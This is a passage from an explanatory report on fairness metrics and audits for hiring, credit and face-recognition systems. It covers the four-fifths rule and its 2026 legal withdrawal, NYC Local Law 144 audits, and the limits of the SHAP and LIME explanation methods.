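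In medicine, the right selection rate depends on who is ill. A screening model might refer 100 of 1,000 people in each of two groups to a specialist, giving an impact ratio of 1.00. If 100 people in the first group have the disease and the model refers 60 of them, it misses 40%. If 50 people in the second group have it and the model refers 45, it misses 10%. The impact ratio doesn't measure this difference. A hospital should compare the groups' false negative rates, meaning the share of ill people the model misses in each.

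Saleiro and colleagues generalise this into a rule that is more useful than their threshold. False negatives, the people who needed help and didn't get it, matter more when a model decides who gets help, and false positives matter more when it decides who faces a penalty or an inspection. In the benefits-fraud example, the ratio of wrongful flags was about 2.4, so the council would have caught the problem even with Aequitas's range, once it had chosen the right metric.

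In risk scoring, fairness metrics can also conflict. A score is calibrated if a given value means the same risk in every group. For example, three in ten people who score 0.3 reoffend, whatever their group. Saleiro and colleagues cite proofs that when groups differ in how often the outcome occurs, a calibrated score can't also have equal false positive and false negative rates. Any imperfect score will then look unfair on at least one metric. Whoever commissions the score has to decide which errors matter most, preferably before seeing the results.

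Some fairness metrics depend on outcomes that an analyst may never see. Lenders, for example, don't learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. The impact ratio is often the only fairness metric an analyst can calculate at the start, and it accurately compares how often different groups received a favorable decision.

### The case for a common threshold

A single number also has advantages for regulators. The four agencies wanted to judge private employers and the government's own hiring by the same principles, and an agency that can't investigate everyone needs a quick way to choose whom to investigate. Watkins and colleagues themselves note that the regulators who use the rule are short of resources. Setting a threshold in advance prevents a developer from picking a convenient one after seeing the results.

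Users also want a threshold. When Saleiro and colleagues asked data scientists and policymakers to try Aequitas before its release, both groups complained that it had too many metrics and no guidance on connecting them to their problem. Leaving the threshold out of a tool may not help much. Watkins and colleagues found a data scientist who looked for one in Fairlearn, didn't find it, and took 80% from AI Fairness 360.

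These are good reasons for a common rule on when to look again, but not for a common definition of fairness, because 0.8 sets a different standard in different decisions, allowing a gap of one point in one case and 18 points in another. A lender or hospital that wants a fixed threshold can set its own in advance, based on how many people it is willing to wrongly refuse or miss. It should also adopt the part of the American rule that most toolkits omit, which is that neither a pass nor a failure is conclusive by itself.

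### The withdrawal of the Guidelines

The federal government is now abandoning the EEOC Guidelines that the four-fifths rule comes from. On 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal opinions to the rest of the executive branch, told the EEOC that the Guidelines were unconstitutional. The opinion's main argument is that the Guidelines allow liability for unequal effects without regard to the employer's likely intent, and so press employers to make decisions by race.

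The opinion keeps a narrower form of disparate impact, for detecting practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination. Aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores would be presumed job-related, and a practice would only have to be a reasonable way of serving a valid business purpose. A complainant would have to prove that the specific practice caused the gap and that an equally effective alternative would reduce it. The opinion also criticizes the validation rules, which require between 19 and 34 "essential" items of documentation, depending on the type of study.

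It never mentions the four-fifths rule, and it accepts that statistics can help prove intentional discrimination. It criticizes what the law requires of an employer once a gap appears. Nothing in it helps to decide whether 0.8 is a good point at which to start looking.

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which regulates hiring by federal agencies, then removed references to the Guidelines from its rules. Its interim rule took effect on 31 July, according to the law firm NT Lakis. OPM kept the requirements that selection procedures be job-related, professionally developed and based on an analysis of the job.

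The EEOC's version is the one that matters for private employers. The commission has put rescinding it on its regulatory agenda, which the law firm Ogletree Deakins describes as a statement of intent that doesn't change the law. The legal news service Law360 reports in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* that the commission has sent a proposed rescission to the White House for review. Sending the proposal for review doesn't by itself rescind the EEOC's version.

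Former EEOC leaders, including former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a rebuttal on 1 July, which the law firm Husch Blackwell summarises in *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). They point out that since 1964 Title VII has also prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, wording that doesn't depend on motive. They add that the opinion relies on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. They call disparate impact "one of the few legal guardrails" for automated hiring, and fear that employers will use AI screening tools without validating them. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) argues that the civil rights test for any screening device still applies to software: "does it actually measure what the job requires?"

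The Justice Department's opinion doesn't amend Title VII or bind the courts. Husch Blackwell advises employers to carry on as before, since rejected applicants can still sue and states can enforce their own laws. The opinion may eventually persuade the Supreme Court, but until it does, private lawsuits are subject to the three-stage test, which comes from the statute, not the Guidelines.

### What a default of 0.8 means without its source

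After the EEOC rescinds the Guidelines, a toolkit with a default of 0.8 will return the same results as before, but the justification for the default will change. A developer could once defend 0.8 as the point at which American regulators would start questioning an employer. If those regulators stop doing so, the default will be a threshold chosen in the 1970s for a purpose that no longer exists.

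The change doesn't affect a German bank or an Indian hospital, because the rule never applied to them. American employers can still use the ratio to find problems early, and New York City's audit law requires impact ratios for some hiring software regardless of what federal agencies do. But employers never had grounds to assume that a court would use 0.8 as its threshold, and they can no longer assume that the government will.

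Using the threshold as a target is riskier. Many toolkits include the "disparate impact remover", also from Feldman and colleagues, which alters a data set until the ratio passes. Watkins and colleagues object that this confuses passing the test with removing discrimination. Using such a tool in hiring may also be illegal. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters did better than others. The Supreme Court ruled that this was itself discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate impact case. The Office of Legal Counsel goes further, treating even a neutral change as intentional discrimination if the employer makes it to alter the racial balance. An employer whose ratio is 0.75 takes less legal risk if it first investigates whether the screening test predicts job performance,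 as the Guidelines call for.

Developers can keep the ratio but remove the default threshold. The software could print each group's rate, the number of people and the confidence interval, and issue a pass or fail only if the user enters a threshold and a reason for it. An American employer might enter 0.8 and cite the Guidelines, with the date it last checked that they were in force, while a hospital would have to give its own reason.

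## Audit reports and test results cited for more than they tested

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers to publish impact ratios for certain hiring tools but sets no pass mark, so readers have to interpret the ratios themselves. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites a news headline from that summer announcing that companies would have to prove their software "isn't sexist or racist", though no audit under the law can prove that.

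A reader can check a claim that cites an audit against the audit's scope: which system the auditor tested, on whose data, for which groups, with what measure, and at what threshold. Any part of the claim that goes beyond that scope needs other evidence.

### What a Local Law 144 audit computes

The law covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), software does this when an employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other factors. Each year the employer must have an independent auditor test the software and must post a summary of the results on its website.

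The New York City rule lists what the auditor must calculate "at a minimum". For a tool that picks candidates, the auditor reports each group's selection rate and impact ratio. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the scoring rate, which is the share of a group that scores above the whole sample's median. The groups are the sexes, the racial and ethnic categories in federal employment reports, and combinations of the two.

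Suppose a tool ignores the applications and gives each of 1,000 people a random score. An audit might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Group | Applicants | Above the median | Scoring rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 520 | 264 | 50.8% | 1.00 |
| Women | 480 | 236 | 49.2% | 0.97 |
| White | 400 | 203 | 50.8% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic | 250 | 127 | 50.8% | 1.00 |
| Black | 200 | 97 | 48.5% | 0.95 |
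| Asian | 150 | 73 | 48.7% | 0.96 |

Every ratio is far above 0.8, and the audit is correct, because random scoring treats the groups alike. But if 300 of these people would do the job well, about 150 of them are in the bottom half, and an employer who interviews only the top half would do equally well by choosing interviewees at random.

Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a reporter who tried an AI interview app, answered entirely in German, and scored 6 out of 9 for competence in English. An app that is equally wrong about everyone will still have excellent impact ratios, because those ratios only compare results between groups.

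Small groups can fail by chance here too. With 20 applicants in a group, a tool that selects at random gives a ratio below 0.8 about one time in four. The city's rule lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, but this doesn't cover a group of 20 in 1,000, which is exactly 2%.

The law doesn't require auditors to compare applicants by age, disability or religion. Consumer Reports mentions a tutoring company that settled a federal lawsuit over software that allegedly rejected women over 55 and men over 60. An audit with only the required comparisons would not show rejection rates by age.

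Another weakness of the scoring rate is that few employers use the median as their cut-off. Suppose 250 of 500 men and 250 of 500 women score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers, and they are 70 men and 30 women, the interview rates are 14% and 6%, and the ratio is 0.43.

### Whose data the auditor used

Auditors must normally use historical data, meaning records of the tool's use on real candidates. They can pool records from several employers that use the same tool. If there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit, they can use test data instead.

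Pooling employers' data can hide a disparity at one of them. An employer that advances 200 of 500 men and 100 of 500 women has a ratio of 0.50. If the other employers in the pool advance 2,250 of 4,500 men and 2,160 of 4,500 women, the pooled ratio is 0.92, and every employer in the pool can post that figure. Gerchick and colleagues found what looked like the same underlying results in reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, all for tools from the vendor HireVue. They couldn't tell whether pooling was the reason, and they often couldn't tell how much of an employer's own data its audit contained.

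Test data can be worse. Gerchick and colleagues collected 44 reports containing 116 audits, and 16% of the reports relied on test data. In at least one case, the auditor made up the applicants' scores with a random-number function in Python. That audit would produce a table much like the one above for any tool, including a badly biased one.

The summary gives only a total for applicants whose sex or race nobody recorded, and 83% of the audits had some. Gerchick and colleagues calculated the range in which a group's true selection rate could fall because of these applicants. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* applicants are of unknown race, the group's true rate lies between *s* ÷ (*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*a* + *x*).

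For example, a tool might select 100 of 200 applicants known to be black, with another 100 applicants of unknown race. If all the unknown applicants were black and the tool rejected them, the black selection rate would be 100 in 300, or 33%. If it selected them all, the rate would be 67%. If the highest group's rate were 50%, the published impact ratio would be 1.00, but the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.67 to 1.33.

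On this worst-case assumption, 70% of the published ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check might actually be below 0.8. They admit that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%. Neither figure shows that the tools discriminated, but a ratio of 0.85 with a third of the applicants missing is weak evidence that a tool did not.

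### From a table of ratios to "no bias"

One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". The table compares that claim with what an audit under the law typically covers.

| | Typical audit | What the claim would need |
|---|---|---|
| Characteristics | Sex, race and ethnicity | Age, disability, religion and others as well |
| Measure | Selection rates, or scores above the median | Errors about who can do the job, at the cut-off each employer uses |
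| People | Applicants of known sex and race, perhaps from several employers | Everyone the tool assesses, at each employer |
| Period | Some past months or years | Every later version of the tool |

The vendor drew a much broader conclusion than the test supported, and readers of the public version had little chance of noticing. The city's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) says a summary must include the number of applicants in each category. Gerchick and colleagues couldn't find those numbers in the vendor's public version, or any count of people with missing data.

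Auditors themselves sometimes claim more than they tested. One auditor gave tools a "pass" on various standards even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed anyone. Another audit report relied entirely on test data and showed every result in green.

Other auditors are more careful about what they sell. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino of the auditing firm Eticas call the legal requirements a minimum set of tests. An auditor can add an age comparison or check whether high scorers do better at the job, but a client who only wants to comply has little reason to pay for the extra tests.

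### Employers' compliance and the city's checks

Most employers have published neither an audit report nor a notice telling applicants about the software. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues trained 155 students to search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

Wright and colleagues don't conclude that the other employers were breaking the law, because an employer might not use such software, or might have decided that its software only advises its recruiters and so falls outside the definition. Of 26 companies that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", since an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer was required to have one.

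The same caution applies to the results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports were below 0.8, but employers chose which audits to post, and those with bad results have an obvious reason to keep them off their websites. Because each audit reports many ratios, a small share of low ratios can still mean that many audits contain at least one. In a larger and later collection, Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8.

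For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts about how they produce these numbers. One said that an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The rules make this easier. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that an audit can exclude some historical data, such as particular periods, as long as it discloses the choice. Another interviewee described a client with no data on gender that assumed half its applicants were women. Some auditors guessed people's race and sex from their names, which the rules prohibit. Some clients argued that because they didn't collect data on ethnicity, their software couldn't be biased.

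Most of the auditors also said that clients expected them to address the four-fifths rule, although Local Law 144 sets no pass mark and never mentions the rule.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is supposed to catch bad audits. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective". The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. DLA Piper reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

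The 17 are potential breaches of the audit law, so citing them as 17 cases of discrimination would be wrong. According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the potential breaches concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and whether companies had posted the results properly. Both write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits.

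The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance in the city. But the 32 companies it reviewed came from researchers' lists of employers that had already posted an audit, so the review could not have found employers that had failed to post a required one. The low number of complaints doesn't support the department's conclusion either, since 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department.

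The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to investigate all the potential violations or to look into why it receives so few complaints. Separately, the city has ordered a study of how such tools affect employees, under the New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026).

### Audits that vendors commissioned

Vendors advertised audits before any law required them. In January 2021 HireVue, which sells software that scores recorded job interviews, announced the results of an audit by ORCAA, the firm of mathematician Cathy O'Neil. HireVue quoted the auditors as finding that its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias.

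ORCAA had examined one use of the software, a set of ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. Alex Engler, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, objected that the report couldn't support a claim about all of HireVue's assessments. It didn't cover the analysis of applicants' faces, which had drawn most of the criticism and which HireVue was by then abandoning. The auditors had stated their scope in the report, but HireVue left it out of its publicity. The finding about early-career assessments may be sound, but an employer hiring experienced managers would have needed a different audit.

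The audit of pymetrics was more open. The company scored applicants on how they played short computer games, using models trained on an employer's existing staff. Wilson and colleagues at Northeastern University inspected its code and data and published the results in 2021 as *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*. They mainly checked whether the company kept its promises, including one to test each model against the four-fifths rule before an employer used it, and concluded that it did.

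The auditors also disclosed that pymetrics had paid for the work and that some of its employees were co-authors. The audit did not cover whether the games measure anything that matters in a job. Critics such as the sociologist Mona Sloane thought that question should come first, and worried that auditing the company's promise would make hiring people by how they play games seem respectable.

That objection is a fair criticism of an employer who reads "audited" as "effective", since the employer would be relying on a measurement of the wrong quantity. It's less fair to Wilson and colleagues, who told readers what they had left out. Their audit established that the code contained the fairness check described in the brochure, which an outsider couldn't have known.

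### IntelliVision's "zero bias"

IntelliVision sells face-recognition software for home security systems. Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies* quotes advertising from 2018 to 2024 in which the company claimed "zero gender or racial bias" and one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices deceptive advertising, challenged both claims in December 2024.

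The accuracy claim was easy to check because IntelliVision had submitted its algorithm to NIST's public tests. The published results contradicted the company's advertising, since the algorithm was not among the 100 best performers as of 19 December 2023.

For the claim about bias, the FTC didn't need to show that the software was biased, only that IntelliVision lacked the evidence to say it wasn't. The company had pointed to its training on "millions of faces", but training data are not a test result. A model trained on a varied set of faces can still make more mistakes with some groups than with others, and finding out requires counting the mistakes for each group. The figure was also exaggerated. According to the FTC's complaint, the company had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of those images.

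In its complaint, the FTC applied the same reasoning to IntelliVision's promise that nobody could fool the system with a photograph or video. The company had done some testing, but too little to support an unqualified promise, and it hadn't compared demographic groups. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Settles IntelliVision Deceptive Facial Recognition Claims* (2025) reports that IntelliVision settled and the FTC made its order final in January 2025. A settlement isn't a court ruling, but other American vendors now have good reason to keep the test results that support each description of their products.

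### Police face recognition and the match threshold

A face-recognition system gives each pair of faces a similarity score and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but makes the system miss more of the people the police are looking for. It can also change how false match rates compare between groups. For example, a hypothetical system might produce two false matches per 10,000 searches for both black and white people at a high threshold, but five for white people and 60 for black people at a lower one. Calling the system unbiased would be reasonable only at the high threshold.

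In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute, published tests of the live face-recognition software used by the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. It found no statistically significant difference in false matches between ethnic groups at higher thresholds, but at lower ones the software wrongly matched black people more often. Shortening this result to "the NPL found no bias" leaves out the threshold condition, which the NPL stated in its report.

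Even when quoted in full, a finding of "no significant difference" is a weaker claim than "no difference". A system set to a high threshold makes very few false matches, so a test may not contain enough of them to reveal a difference that exists.

In December 2025 the Home Office published NPL tests of another system, which police use to search the Police National Database for faces from images such as shop camera footage. At the lower threshold tested, it returned false matches far more often for black and Asian people than for white people, and most often for black women. The *Guardian* and Liberty Investigates reported that police chiefs had raised the threshold after learning of the problem, then reversed the decision when forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. A good result at the higher threshold doesn't show how the system performs for an officer using the lower one.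 The 2023 result is even less relevant, because it concerns different software.

### Whether a narrow audit is better than none

Many of the auditors whom Groves and colleagues interviewed liked the aims of Local Law 144 but thought it worked badly. One defended it as "the first pancake", which always comes out badly but has to be made before the others. Some had seen clients begin to document their AI systems and discuss them with staff. Gerchick and colleagues were able to find the gaps in the audits because the audits were published, whereas before the law outsiders had almost nothing to examine.

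Groves and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the law has failed to protect applicants. An employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.4 may publish the figure and keep using the tool. One interviewee thought the audits could at least help people sue, while another doubted that a rejected applicant could gather enough proof to complain successfully.

The case for narrow audits is strongest when the alternative is no testing at all. It is weaker if the audit replaces something better, such as a study of whether the tool predicts job performance, or if it reassures a worried employer that might otherwise have looked for better evidence.

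In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn of "abstraction errors" in auditing the most capable AI systems, such as testing one component and drawing a conclusion about the whole company. To avoid false reassurance, they want each audit to state its scope, how much assurance it gives and the assumptions it rests on, and they want its findings to lapse automatically when a key assumption stops being true. They still see value in limited audits, since they recommend the lowest of their four levels of assurance as a baseline for these systems.

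Hiring auditors could easily adopt most of this. An honest summary for the random tool would be: "In last year's data, the tool gave above-median scores to similar shares of each sex and racial group. We did not test for age or disability, or check whether high scorers do the job better." An employer who read the second sentence might ask for the missing tests before buying the tool.

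## Explanation methods: what SHAP and LIME can and cannot show

New York's audits compare groups, but someone turned down by a lender or employer usually wants to know what in their own file led to the decision. People often use the feature-attribution methods SHAP and LIME to find out, and Kaye and Dixon found both in official AI guidance. The meaning of their scores depends on how each method calculates them. For SHAP, it depends most on how the calculation handles an input it leaves out.

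### How SHAP divides an output among the inputs

SHAP uses a formula that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the inputs as the team and the model's output as the winnings. Input i receives

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

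Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum covers every group S of inputs that doesn't include i. |S| is the number of inputs in S. The first bracket is the fraction of all possible orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. v(S) is the model's expected output when only the inputs in S are known, so the second bracket is the change in that expectation when i is added to S.

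SHAP reveals the applicant's details one at a time, records how much each one changes the expected output, and averages those changes over every possible order. Lundberg and Lee proved that this is the only way to divide the difference between the applicant's output and the average output so that the shares add up to that difference and two other conditions hold. Absent inputs must get a share of zero, and an input's share must not fall when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before. But the proof takes as given the function v, which assigns an expected output to each set of revealed details, and someone still has to choose that function.

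Twenty inputs can form more than a million groups, so general-purpose SHAP software examines only a sample of them. A faster algorithm can compute SHAP values exactly for models built from decision trees, which are common in credit scoring.

### What it means to leave an input out

Most trained models need a value for every input, so the software can't simply delete one. It fills the gap with values from other people and averages the outputs. There are two ways to choose those values:

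- The conditional version draws them from people who share the details already revealed. If the applicant is 20, it fills in the credit histories of other 20-year-olds.
- The interventional version draws them from everyone. It might give the 20-year-old a credit history of 25 years.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP in the first way. Their general-purpose algorithm, Kernel SHAP, approximates this in the second way, assuming that the inputs are independent.

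*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) contains the smallest case in which the two versions disagree. A model takes two inputs, x1 and x2, but returns x1 and ignores x2. In the data, x2 always equals x1, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the average output is 0.5. For the case (1,1) the output is 1, and the 0.5 above the average must be divided between the inputs.

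| Inputs revealed | Expected output, conditional | Expected output, interventional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 only | 1 | 1 |
| x2 only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two versions differ only in the third row. In the conditional version, learning that x2 is 1 also reveals that x1 is 1, so the expected output rises to 1. Whichever input comes first gets the whole 0.5, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each receives 0.25. In the interventional version, x2 never changes the expected output, so x1 receives 0.5 and x2 receives 0.

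Now suppose x1 is a code for the applicant's district, x2 is their ethnic group, and an output of 1 means a refusal. The model refuses everyone in one ethnic group and nobody in the other, yet the interventional version gives ethnicity a value of exactly zero. The zero correctly shows that the model's formula doesn't use ethnicity, but it doesn't mean outcomes are equal across ethnic groups. The conditional version's 0.25 reveals the association between ethnicity and refusal, but it isn't proof that the model uses ethnicity.

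The conditional value also depends on which other inputs are in the table. If the lender adds a school code that is another exact copy of x1, each of the three inputs receives about 0.17. Ethnicity's share falls by a third, although the model's decisions don't change. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) points out that two fairness audits of effectively the same model can therefore give different results, depending on whether the auditor counts near-duplicates as separate inputs.

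The interventional version avoids this problem but runs the model on people who couldn't exist. If the training data included no 20-year-old with 25 years of credit history, the model's output for one may be arbitrary, but it still counts towards the average. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two versions a catch-22.

Janzing and colleagues prefer the interventional version because it isolates what the model does with its inputs, and they note that SHAP's software for tree models has since moved to it. Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on the application. They found that different versions worked better for credit risk and for biological discovery. An applicant who asks what the lender's model did with their file needs the interventional version, while a biologist looking for genes related to a disease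 may be more interested in patterns in the data.

SHAP values also depend on the scale used for averaging. Many credit models add up log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of default, then convert the total into a probability. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) shows that averaging log-odds generally gives different attributions from averaging probabilities. In its example, the missing details make the log-odds either 0 or 4 with equal chance. The average log-odds is 2, which corresponds to a default probability of 88%, but the average of the two probabilities is 74%. A SHAP value is hard to interpret unless the report also states the version, the comparison group and the scale.

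### How LIME fits a line

LIME is a year older than SHAP and doesn't start from a formula for fair shares. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe four steps:

1. Divide the case into parts that the software can switch off, such as the words in an email or patches of a photograph.
2. Switch off parts at random to make many variations of the case, and run the model on each one.
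3. Give each variation a weight of exp(−D² ÷ σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.
4. Fit a linear equation to the weighted results, using only a few of the parts. The coefficients are the explanation.

If σ is 1, a variation at distance 0.5 has a weight of 0.78 and one at distance 2 has a weight of 0.02, so the equation mostly describes how the model behaves close to the case. If the model's output curves sharply even there, a linear equation will fit it poorly. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the fit and showing the user the result. The choice of parts can also hide the reason for the model's output. They give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", a decision that no selection of patches can explain.

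Because the second step is random, the coefficients can shift slightly between runs, and two inputs of similar importance can swap ranks. Ribeiro and colleagues expected the weighting to make LIME fairly robust to this noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that LIME's explanations involve sources of uncertainty that users shouldn't overlook. Fixing the random seed makes every run identical, but it only hides the uncertainty. It is better to run LIME several times with different seeds and values of σ, and rely only on the inputs that consistently rank near the top.

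Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's regression returns Shapley values when it uses one particular set of weights, and Kernel SHAP works this way. With LIME's usual weights, the contributions may not add up to the model's output.

### Debugging a model

Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME to help people decide whether to trust a model, and their experiments support that use. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 suggested that it might be using snow. After the students saw LIME's explanations for the same pictures, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The study had no control group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations,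 so some of the improvement may have come from extra thought.

Another of their classifiers sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism. It was right 94% of the time on test data, but LIME's explanations highlighted words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. The word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier was only 57% accurate on web pages from other sources. A version trained without many of the misleading words did worse on the original test (89%) but better on the web pages (69%). Most people without machine-learning expertise could pick the better version by comparing explanations, even though its test score was lower.

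In both experiments, LIME's explanations gave a developer reason to suspect a flaw that could be confirmed in another way, for example by testing the classifier on a photo of a wolf without snow. A few false suspicions do little harm. It is riskier to conclude that a model is sound because its explanations look sensible.

Kumar and colleagues describe a study in which Kaur and colleagues observed and surveyed data scientists using interpretability tools, including SHAP's software. Many participants misunderstood what a SHAP analysis represents but still used it to decide whether a model was ready to deploy. Kumar and colleagues also cite a study in which project managers at a company declared a model useful as soon as they saw that its most important features matched their business intuition. A third study tested whether SHAP helped people judge if individual predictions were correct, and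 found no evidence that it did.

### Telling an applicant why a lender refused credit

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the detailed rules that implement it. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*, identifies two aims: helping consumers to improve their credit or correct errors, and discouraging discrimination by making lenders explain themselves. The main requirements are these:

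- The notice must give the specific "principal reasons" for the refusal.
- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- The lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.
- There is no fixed number of reasons, but the official commentary suggests that more than four are unlikely to help.

The commentary lets lenders choose how they select reasons. In one of its examples, the lender compares the applicant with people who only just qualified and names the factors on which the applicant fell furthest behind.

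The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces these rules, issued a circular in 2022 stating that using a complicated model did not excuse lenders from complying. It added in a footnote that explanations based on approximate models might not be accurate enough. The CFPB withdrew the circular in 2025, but lenders must still give accurate reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) reports that a 2026 rule then removed Regulation B's "effects test", its counterpart to disparate impact, but kept the requirement to send notices. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations are challenging the CFPB's changes to Regulation B in court, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release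 from one of the organisations representing them.

From 1 January 2027, Colorado will require banks to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse a loan or account, and let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). A full list of the data can reveal an error in an input that SHAP ranks too low to appear in a notice.

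Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a right to explanation to people significantly affected by decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including systems that assess creditworthiness. They can ask the organisation using the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. SHAP values might help explain the main elements of a credit decision, but not the system's role in it, because they don't show whether a loan officer reviewed the score or could have overruled it.

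Neither Regulation B nor the AI Act prescribes SHAP or LIME, so a lender has to show that its chosen method identifies the right reasons. Shanklin and colleagues examined a procedure that researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed. The procedure groups related inputs into factors and uses Shapley values to calculate each factor's share of the gap between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile. The factors with the largest shares become the reasons in the notice.

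The choice of reference customer can change the main reason given for a refusal. Suppose a risk score adds two points for each missed payment and one point for every 10% of the credit-card limit in use. An applicant who has missed three payments and uses 80% of the limit is refused. Compared with an excellent customer who has missed none and uses 10%, the applicant gets 6 extra points for missed payments and 7 for card use. Compared with someone who barely qualified, who has missed none and uses 50%, the applicant still gets 6 extra points for missed payments but only 3 for card use, so the main reason changes from card use to missed payments.

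SHAP's usual reference, the average applicant, isn't ideal either, because a notice should explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it. Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference close to the approval threshold. The bank's procedure allows this, but its published illustration used a profile well above average on every input.

The less important reasons are also less stable. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared SHAP rankings across different models of credit-card default in Taiwan. The strongest and weakest variables kept similar ranks, but those in the middle often moved. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that some instability is unavoidable. When inputs are strongly correlated, equally good models can rely on different ones, so no ranking can be faithful to each model, stay the same across them and put every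 pair of inputs in order. A notice can still be accurate about the model the lender used. But if two correlated inputs swap places whenever the lender retrains the model, combining them into one factor makes sense.

*Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (FinRegLab, 2023) reports the most relevant practical tests. FinRegLab, an American non-profit research centre, worked with two Stanford professors and seven companies, including H2O.ai and Fiddler AI, to evaluate explanation tools on three kinds of task: generating individual notices, managing fair-lending risks and general oversight of models. Some techniques gave reliable information about important aspects of a model's behaviour, but no technique or tool was best at every task. The funders included JPMorgan Chase, and participating companies sell tools or services to lenders, although FinRegLab states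 that its analysis was independent.

SHAP can therefore support a refusal notice if the lender computes the values exactly for the model that made the decision and uses a suitable reference. LIME is harder to defend because it describes a simpler approximation of the model. The CFPB's warning about approximations no longer has official force, but the accuracy requirement behind it still applies.

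### Telling a person what to change

One aim of the notices is to help consumers improve their credit, but a list of accurate reasons can still be bad advice. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high card use together add 4 to an applicant's log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

| Factor | Shapley value | Improvement from correcting this factor alone |
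|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High card use | 2 | 4 |

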